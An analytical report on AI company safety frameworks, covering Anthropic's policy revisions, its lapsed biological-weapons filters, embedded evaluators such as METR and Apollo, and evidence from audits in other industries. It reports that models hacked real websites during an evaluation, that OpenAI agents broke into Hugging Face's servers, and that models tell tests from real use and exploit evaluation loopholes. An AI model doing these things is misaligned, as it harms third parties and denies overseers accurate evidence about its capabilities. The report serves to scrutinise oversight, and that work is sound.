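Anthropic said that wet-lab evidence had remained ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time a study ends. An essay published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, supports the point about timing. Its author, who helped to run the trial, counted four new frontier models released during it. Four people had spent more than a year setting it up. The essay suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests can be trusted.

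But the author also considers the result very informative, because it surprised most experts and led several to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result and one another's forecasts. "Ambiguous" therefore seems slightly too pessimistic, since the trial narrowed the disagreement even though it did not settle whether models had crossed a threshold.

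The trial also bears on the value of the classifiers, although it did not test them. The researchers used models with safety classifiers switched off, so they were estimating part of the harm that would occur without the regime. A safeguard cannot prevent more harm than the unguarded model would have caused, so if mid-2025 models gave novices little practical help, blocking that help can't have reduced the risk from novices by much. The classifiers may still have been worthwhile as protection against skilled users or as preparation for later models.

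A future trial could measure the safeguards themselves by adding a third group that uses the same models with the classifiers on. According to METR's essay, the first trial cost $1.9 million, and adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. The difference between the two AI groups would directly estimate what the classifiers prevent, at least among novices in a laboratory.

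### When crossing a threshold is expensive

Karnofsky's most serious criticism of the old policy is that it distorted the company's judgement of risk. Staff understood the higher thresholds to require protection against hackers working for governments. He saw no way to achieve that within a couple of years without pausing AI development or doing something close to it. Finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have badly damaged the company, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the model had not crossed it. He does not think that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

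A simple calculation shows how this can happen without dishonesty. Suppose staff think there is a probability *p* that a model has crossed a threshold. If they declare a crossing and are wrong, the cost is *C*, in delays and unnecessary safeguards. If they fail to declare a real one, the cost is *L*. The expected cost of declaring is (1 − *p*) × *C*, and the expected cost of not declaring is *p* × *L*, so they should declare a crossing when

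*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

If *C* is 1 and *L* is 9, staff should declare a crossing whenever they think it more than 10 per cent likely. If the policy attaches a long pause to the threshold, *C* might rise to 36, and they should wait until they are 80 per cent sure. A model with a 40 per cent chance of having crossed would therefore count as dangerous in the first case and acceptable in the second. Much of *L* would fall on the public, so a company that counted only its own losses would wait even longer. These calculations assume that staff estimate *p* without bias.

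Anthropic's conduct in 2025 fits this pattern. The ASL-3 safeguards were manageable, and the company activated them as a precaution, without proof that its model had crossed the threshold. Nobody knows whether it would have been as cautious about ASL-4, because it rewrote the policy before it had to decide.

The new version of Anthropic's policy drops the promise to pause, which removes most of the consequences of an unfavorable finding. Karnofsky expects this to make honest reports easier to write. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz repeats another critic's objection that a company that can't trust itself to measure capabilities when the answer might force a pause has shown that self-regulation does not work. The incentive problem is real, but Anthropic could also have addressed it by keeping the promise and letting someone else decide whether a model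 had crossed the threshold.

The thresholds have kept changing since February. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, saying that the change would track the danger better. The threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make these weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In August the company reported that its models might significantly help people trying to make these weapons but did not meet the new threshold.

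Anthropic had less to gain from avoiding the finding than it would have had under the old rules, although the sequence looks convenient. Under the current policy, crossing this threshold would mainly oblige the company to extend its existing protections to more uses and write recommendations for policymakers. The threshold for automated AI research still has serious consequences. If a model crosses it while Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, the company has promised to delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic revised that threshold in April and again in July, saying the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

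### Lesson or broken promise?

Some critics accused Anthropic of presenting a dropped commitment as something it had learned. Mowshowitz writes that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. He describes the new policy as a plan of action with nothing in it to block the release of a dangerous model. The policy calls for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, but Anthropic itself decides whether the argument is strong.

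Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that getting one developer to pause alone was never a central aim. He had been pressing for the change for about a year. But he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. The original 2023 text supports the critics on this point. According to Williams and Freund, it let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version added a broader exception for rivals that reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

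Anthropic seems to have learned from experience that its thresholds were ambiguous. Its other main argument for the revision is that a company that pauses alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. But that objection was already familiar in 2023, when the people who designed these policies discussed it. The change on competition is therefore better described as a change in what the company was prepared to promise than as a lesson from experience.

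Williams and Freund started with a negative view of the revision and became more positive as they studied it. They think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return. But they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they would rather it be open about that than make a promise it would not keep. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and replaced the old commitment with two kinds of publication. Risk Reports assess the overall danger from its models every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals. Their main reservation is that Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework", because it sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact.

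### Eleven months without filters

The second Risk Report, published in August 2026, showed that a company can be badly wrong about its own safeguards. Anthropic pays outside contractors to converse with its models and rate the answers, and it uses the resulting data in training. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological weapons classifiers did not run on any of this traffic. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Many of the firms that hired them did not screen well enough to keep out even low-skilled people who wanted to build a weapon.

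A setting intended for internal use had switched off the blocking. It had also switched off the logging, so the exchanges never reached the company's review systems. The gap was still open when Anthropic listed the ASL-3 safeguards among its policy's successes in February 2026. The company's Risk Report that month rated the risk "very low" without considering the contractors' platforms. Anthropic has since revised that rating to "low".

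This looks like an honest mistake, because the company corrected its own published rating when it could probably have kept quiet. It concerned behaviour, the link in the chain that an internal safety body ought to know best. Staff knew they had built and activated the classifiers, and assumed these were running wherever they were needed.

Anthropic then had one of its models search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk. That seems plausible, but it depends on how well the model searched. Anthropic also acknowledged an "increased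 likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Anthropic learned of some other failures only after something outside the company prompted it to look. A tip in April 2026 led it to discover that a few contractors had gained unauthorised access to its models. For about two weeks, they could use one of the most capable models without the biological classifiers. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Mowshowitz describes an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed this only in a later review, which it began after similar events at OpenAI.

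Mowshowitz had doubted the value of Risk Reports, but he now says these disclosures proved him wrong, because Anthropic revealed a lot of alarming information that it did not have to share. He says he is assuming that Anthropic did not leave out the worst.

### Could the company's own checks expose a useless policy?

Suppose that Anthropic's classifiers blocked every dangerous biology question, and that everyone they blocked simply used another company's model. Staff would be following the policy perfectly without reducing the harm. The current version of the policy contains several internal checks, but few of them could bring this to light:

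| Check | What it can find | Could it show that the policy is followed but useless? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Decisions and contracts that conflict with the policy | Possibly, but measuring the policy's effect is not a listed duty |
| Channel for reporting noncompliance | Breaches that staff know about | No |
| Yearly outside review of procedure | Steps that the company skipped | No |
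| Graded roadmap | Safety goals that the company missed | Only if a goal tests how well a safeguard works |
| Risk Reports | Remaining risk and failed safeguards | Partly |

The Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the policy, approves decisions about models, interprets unclear rules and can propose changes. This work helps the officer see which rules waste effort, but it also gives the officer a reason to think well of the policy.

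Anthropic's channel for reporting violations of its safety policy is stronger than it used to be. An earlier version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised staff a way to report possible violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff can now choose another recipient, including an executive who does not report to the officer, and a complaint about the officer goes to at least one board member. The board receives an update every quarter, and the company promises to protect staff from retaliation for reporting. This should help when someone knows a colleague has broken a rule. But an engineer who thinks the rule achieves nothing has no violation to report, and staff can't report gaps they haven't noticed.

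An outside firm or group conducts the yearly review, but the policy limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published every Risk Report on time without checking whether the reports were right.

Anthropic grades its own progress on the roadmap. Many of the goals are to start a project or publish a document, so meeting them would show only that the company had completed those tasks. A more useful goal is for its internal testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting weaknesses. Progress on this would show whether Anthropic's safeguards withstand attack, which is a leading indicator of misuse. Karnofsky expects that embarrassment and poor performance reviews will be enough to make people take the goals seriously, but he admits that this is an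 open question.

Risk Reports come closest to addressing whether the policy reduces risk, because they must discuss how effective the safeguards are and how much risk remains. But they estimate the risk with the policy in place. Measuring the reduction would also require an estimate of the risk without the policy, taking into account what people could do with rival models. The policy requires a comparison with competitors only when Anthropic believes that risk across the industry is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk.

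Anthropic's staff can comment on drafts of its reports, and at least 200 employees must receive the full final version. For the August report, Anthropic also used one of its own models to check the draft against internal messages and documents. The model's review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic published the criticism. The model was hardly independent, since it was reviewing its developer's account of itself and related models, but it had access to records that no outsider had seen. Outside experts have also begun to review parts of the reports. METR (2026), for example, reviewed the section on automated research in the February report.

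Internal staff can sometimes recognise a useless rule without a formal check. Anthropic's original policy required a full round of testing every three months. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, after finding that the schedule led teams to prioritise frequent tests over better ones. Staff could see this because the schedule affected their own work. They would find it much harder to notice whether a filter had prevented an attack outside the company.

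### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a comparable assessment of whether its framework has worked. The Next Web wrote in August 2026 that no rival had released anything similar to Anthropic's disclosures about its safeguards. OpenAI has published reports on incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but explaining a failure is not the same as assessing the policy that was supposed to prevent it.

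This makes the companies hard to compare, because ranking them by the failures they admit would put the most candid one last. Outsiders know about Anthropic's ambiguous thresholds, dropped promise and 11 months of missing filters largely because it looked for problems and published what it found. Its rivals may have avoided such mistakes, or they may have made them without noticing or without telling anyone.

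## What can outside reviewers learn about company safety policies?

Outsiders can check a company's safety policy in four main ways: grading the published document, comparing the company's promises with public evidence, reviewing an unredacted internal risk report, or working inside the company. Each successive method lets a reviewer see more but depends more on the company's permission. Reviewers have found promises too vague to break and arguments that needed more evidence, but they have not estimated how much any policy reduces risk.

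### Grading the documents

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible. For each company and criterion, the researchers published a score, the passages behind it and their reasoning, so readers can dispute individual scores.

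Some criteria count for more than others. The overall score is a weighted average:

overall score = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + w₆₅ × s₆₅

Here each *s* is the company's percentage score on one criterion, and each *w* is that criterion's weight. The weights add up to 1. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", which is the score of an imaginary company that matches the best of the 12 on every criterion. Suppose there were only two criteria, with equal weights. If one company scored 80 and 0 and another scored 20 and 60, each would have an overall score of 40, but the ceiling would be 70. The real ceiling was 54 per cent, three times the median. A typical company could therefore reach that score by promising only what at least one competitor had already promised.

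| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The four ceilings average 53.75 per cent, which rounds to the overall figure, so the study appears to weight the four areas equally. Someone who cares more about security than governance could reasonably weight the areas differently and get a different ranking. The standard comes from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on this study.

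Governance has the widest gap between median and ceiling, perhaps because companies can copy governance practices from other industries. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling, and within it every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it is willing to accept. Without that figure, neither staff nor outsiders have a target against which to judge a policy's results.

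A high score would still not show that a company's models were less dangerous. The criteria cover whether a company has put a commitment in writing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not do what they have written and that the scores do not measure the quality of a commitment. Anthropic earned the top score in 2025, during the 11 months when its biological weapons filters were not running on its contractors' conversations.

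Nobody has tested whether the practices behind the 65 criteria reduce the risk from AI, so even a company that kept every promise might not be much safer. Stelling and colleagues point out that aviation and nuclear power refined their practices by learning from accidents over decades, and AI developers have had little time to do the same. With 12 companies and very few severe incidents, a researcher could not establish whether higher scores are associated with less harm.

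Low scores are also ambiguous, since a company may do more than its written policy says. California's SB 53 gives large developers a reason to write vaguely, because it lets the state fine them for violating their own frameworks. A lawyer could reasonably advise replacing "will pause" with "may consider pausing", which would lower the company's score and its legal risk without changing what its engineers do.

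The grades are more useful for finding promises that nobody could enforce. Most of the companies qualify important actions, including pausing development, with phrases such as "as appropriate", and many do not make clear who makes the final decision. By scoring policies repeatedly, reviewers can also see when a company has weakened its own. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the current frameworks may be better for helping companies improve their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

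### Checking promises against public evidence

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing models before release, protecting model weights, reporting publicly on what the models can do and helping users to recognise AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into detailed indicators and awards points where the researchers found public evidence that a company had acted.

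The companies scored 53 per cent on average, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence. A company may protect its weights well but not disclose how, since a detailed description could help a thief. New York City's missing bias audits were ambiguous in the same way. Such scores therefore partly measure how much a company discloses. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish how they meet each commitment, in a form others can verify.

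Keeping these promises also does not guarantee control over a model. OpenAI ranked first in 2025, but in July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. A government that had used the ranking to decide which company needed the least supervision would have chosen badly. Still, one incident does not discredit the ranking, and the commitments covered much more than the security of test environments.

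### Reviewing an unredacted risk report

A reviewer with confidential access can examine the company's argument as well as its public record. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has done this several times for Anthropic. In early 2026 it reviewed a report on the risk that the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of people relying on it. METR received the unredacted report and other materials. It judged whether the information was adequate and the reasoning sound, explained where it disagreed, and recommended further work.

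METR reviewed two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March. It published both reviews, with an appendix explaining the differences, and advised readers to consult the first. This was a sensible precaution, because a company could otherwise fix a weak argument after seeing the criticism and leave the public with only the approving review.

METR reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the unpublished evidence it saw: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where this evidence had influenced its conclusions.

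METR could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion, but much of that evidence came from the company, and METR took some things on trust. It probably would not have noticed a wrong answer to one of the two dozen questions unless the answer conflicted with something else it had seen. The company's staff can also be wrong. Anthropic did not yet know about its missing filters when it wrote the February report, so even someone who reviewed the unredacted biology section could not have learned about them there.

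In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's staff have felt pressure to find that models had not crossed expensive thresholds, so an outside judgement on this point is particularly valuable. But the review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after mid-July, which was too late to influence how Anthropic handled the models in the summer.

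Redactions limit what everyone except the reviewer can learn from an outside review. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview researchers. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In response, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

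Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a fair reason here, since faster AI development is the danger METR was assessing. The redactions still considerably limit what readers can check. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its choice among them. A second reviewer, under the same duty of confidentiality, could check that choice without publishing anything sensitive.

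### Working inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess its models (pledge quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar promise.

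Anthropic and OpenAI then had to agree terms with evaluators. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened.

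Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists three exceptions: customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other developers, but says it will generally try to share such details when they really matter.

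Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thought the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they covered. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators in the middle tier see less but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

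OpenAI announced its own programme a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with METR and three research organisations: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary a good deal, and most are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

| Reviewer | Task and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and practices; similar access to internal risk teams | No veto; redactions in set categories, which METR can criticise |
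| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months; test four claims about whether models covertly work against the company; approved staff only | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in one large training run; second assessment not yet agreed | OpenAI's usual practice is to redact confidential information |
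| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; review selected tests of model behaviour, using a handful of models | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study the inner workings of models during training | Will publish some findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions. Transluce will similarly list what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce also promises to give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people outside the company's management will see the findings withheld from the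 public.

### Are the reviewers independent?

The reviewers have not taken fees from the companies they assess, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. METR runs on donations, although AI companies have given it free use of their models. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, and OpenAI covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. The contracts also leave the reviewers some room to protest publicly if a company redacts too much or refuses access.

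The companies still choose their reviewers. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and it selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest others. A reviewer that hopes to return for a second, longer assessment has some reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if it never alters a finding. In other industries, researchers have tested whether auditors report differently when the companies they inspect no longer choose and pay them.

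SE Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too close to the company, has too few staff and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors would normally have to withdraw over some relationships of this kind. Friendship could affect which explanations a reviewer finds plausible when the evidence is unclear. It does not stop a reviewer from criticising a company, and METR has published disagreements with Anthropic.

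The argument that embedded assessors lack authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its arrangement with the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. METR works at Anthropic by consent, so Anthropic could end the arrangement if it disliked the findings, which a bank cannot do with its examiners. Embedded assessors also lack the power to issue subpoenas, which California's attorney general could use against OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

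Critics of OpenAI's programme complain more specifically that it falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The critics are right that the programme falls short of the promise, since Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

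Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what it covers. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions the article cites come from the announcements. Because of these restrictions, a finding of no covert misbehaviour would apply only to the models and periods Apollo has agreed to examine, not to the rest of the company.

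### What embedded reviewers could find

An evaluator inside a company has a real chance of catching failures that a document review would miss. Someone with access to Anthropic's internal systems might have asked which conversations the biological filters covered and discovered that contractors' conversations were missing. METR's role at Anthropic also includes checking whether the company follows its own policy. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its policy. He welcomes them as useful investigations with credible partners, but they test particular claims about models, so favorable reports might not show whether OpenAI had followed its framework.

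Access does not help much without time to use it. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI for a total of six days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details. Evaluators in that position can't examine everything they are allowed to see, and may know no more about some points than the staff who briefed them.

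Embedded reviewers also have limited evidence about harm. METR's agreement with Anthropic excludes customer data for good privacy reasons, but much of the evidence of real misuse would be in that data. METR can therefore study whether a filter works in tests more easily than whether dangerous customers got past it. An evaluator at Anthropic also would not see whether people the filter turned away then used another company's model.

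A reviewer who works at several companies could help estimate what would have happened without a particular safeguard. If one developer had the safeguard and another did not, the reviewer could compare how often the same problem occurred at each. METR seems well placed to try this because it now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. But its team at Anthropic works behind a barrier that excludes even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects, and the companies have discussed barring evaluators from serving two of them at once. These rules protect trade secrets but prevent the comparison that would be most informative about whether a policy works. A government evaluator with access to both companies could make the comparison confidentially and publish only the result.

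### Why the effect remains uncertain

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a research review guided by more than 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It reports that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 and that most risk management measures remain voluntary. An update by the same team, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), concludes that it is "often uncertain how effective current measures are at preventing harms". This evidence is not fully independent of SaferAI's grades, since Malcolm Murray worked on both, but it draws on much more research.

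Researchers struggle to evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions, or to collect systematic data on how well they work, partly because companies develop and release models so quickly. Attackers also change their methods, and a safeguard that works for one use may not work for another. Reviewers may therefore learn little about the protection a framework provides now from results on last year's model.

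Testing before release has also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Most frameworks use such tests to decide when stricter safeguards are necessary, so a company whose tests miss a dangerous capability can follow its framework fully and still release the model without the safeguards it needs.

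## What have studies of inspections and audits in other industries shown?

Researchers in other fields have sometimes measured what a compliance regime achieved. Four studies cover factory audits in India, workplace inspections in California, bank regulation in Germany and data breach laws across the United States. Each compared businesses, loans or states that were subject to a rule with similar ones that were not. The results range from a clear benefit to a costly failure, and in all four the regulator's ordinary records would have been misleading.

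### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to have an outside auditor measure their emissions in three seasons each year and report to the state's pollution control board. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, as employers do under New York City's hiring law. As safeguards, auditors must be recertified every two years, may not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether this system produced accurate reports and whether a different one would do better.

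They studied all 473 factories that were eligible for these audits in two industrial regions. About half, chosen at random, entered a reformed system for two years. It differed from the ordinary one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900).
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
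- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to these re-checks.

Factories in the ordinary system paid auditors about 24,000 rupees on average, less than the cost of taking and analysing all the required samples, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some factories in the ordinary system. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these factories exceeded the legal limit for suspended particulate matter (small airborne particles such as soot), but the re-checks found that 59 per cent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just within the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent of the re-check readings. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limits was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the re-checks.

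In the reformed system, this gap shrank to about 5 points. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported more violations at factories that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The fall was mostly in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a fall of about 60 milligrams per litre. Factories that discharged without further treatment averaged 191 milligrams per litre, and the limit was 30.

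A factory could cut its pollution a good deal and still break the law. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 points, which could have been due to chance. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, probably because of how the board applied its penalties. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits gave the worst polluters reason to fear punishment, and might have achieved much less under a regulator that rarely punished anyone.

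The board already considered the audit reports useless for enforcement, so they did not mislead it. But a regulator that trusted the reports would have believed that 83 per cent of readings in the ordinary system were within the limits. It would also have concluded that the reform had failed, because auditors in the reformed group had started reporting truthfully, and their reports showed higher pollution and a compliance rate 15 percentage points lower.

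Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes because they introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they had not randomised its timing. The estimated fall in emissions also depends partly on a few very high readings in the ordinary group. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimated fall shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reasons to think the high readings were real, including those factories' records of earlier violations.

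The trial is strong evidence against letting companies choose and pay their own auditors without any re-checking, but weaker evidence for any single remedy. For example, a city might pay for bias audits from a common fund but still let employers choose the auditor, an arrangement that nobody tested in Gujarat. The same caution applies to reviewers such as METR, who take no fee from AI companies but still work at their invitation.

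### Workplace inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these employers with 409 that the agency had not chosen. The employers in each pair were in the same industry and region of the state, and were as close as possible in number of employees.

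Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected employers relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The improvement seemed to last for at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. They found no sign that inspections put employers out of business. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 per cent of the others. The estimated effects on employment, payroll and sales were all slightly positive and could easily have been due to chance. The plausible range for sales ran from a fall of 8.4 per cent to a rise of 8.8 per cent, so some harm to business remains possible.

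Levine (2012), who presented the results to a congressional subcommittee, explained that researchers could not have obtained them from the agency's usual records because inspectors often visit a workplace just after an accident or a complaint. Inspected workplaces therefore tend to have more injuries than others, which can make inspections look useless or even harmful.

A comparison over time can have the opposite fault. Suppose a factory that normally has 10 injuries a year has 16 in one unlucky year, gets an inspection and goes back to 10. The agency would record a 38 per cent fall after the visit, even if the inspector had achieved nothing.

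The injury logs that employers must keep are also unreliable for this purpose, because inspectors often find them incomplete and order employers to improve them. If a factory recorded 10 of its 15 injuries before an inspection and all 13 afterwards, its log would show a 30 per cent rise even though injuries had fallen. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large US manufacturing plants more than doubled after the federal safety agency fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Levine and colleagues avoided this problem by using claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees. An inspection gives employers no reason to record those claims differently.

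Levine also warned Congress about a voluntary federal programme for employers with good safety practices. Its members had injury rates far below their industry averages, but they needed a below-average rate to join and stay in. Even if the programme's methods did nothing, only employers whose injuries happened to fall would qualify. A certificate for AI developers with few reported incidents would make its holders look safe in the same way.

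The California study was slightly less rigorous than a clinical trial, though Levine described the two as comparable. The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its random sample, so they had to build their own comparison group, and inspectors had some discretion over which of the selected employers they visited. For these reasons, the US Department of Labor's review of *Randomized Government Safety Inspections* classified the study as well conducted but not experimental, and rated its evidence of cause and effect as moderate. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large hidden difference between them less likely, but Cal/OSHA could easily have settled the question by keeping the list.

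The study measured the effect of being inspected, not of the whole regime. Employers who fear an inspection may also take more care. If they do, injuries were lower in both groups than they would have been without Cal/OSHA, and the 9.4 per cent figure excludes that benefit. The study also provides little evidence about inspections that follow complaints, the main way New York City has enforced its hiring law.

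### German banks and their own risk models

The German study examined a regime in which, as under AI safety frameworks, the regulated companies assessed their own risks. Under international rules known as Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could use its own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year. The estimate helped determine how much capital the bank needed for the loan. Supervisors had to approve each model, and banks had to validate it every year. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the study adopted this approach, but they included the largest.

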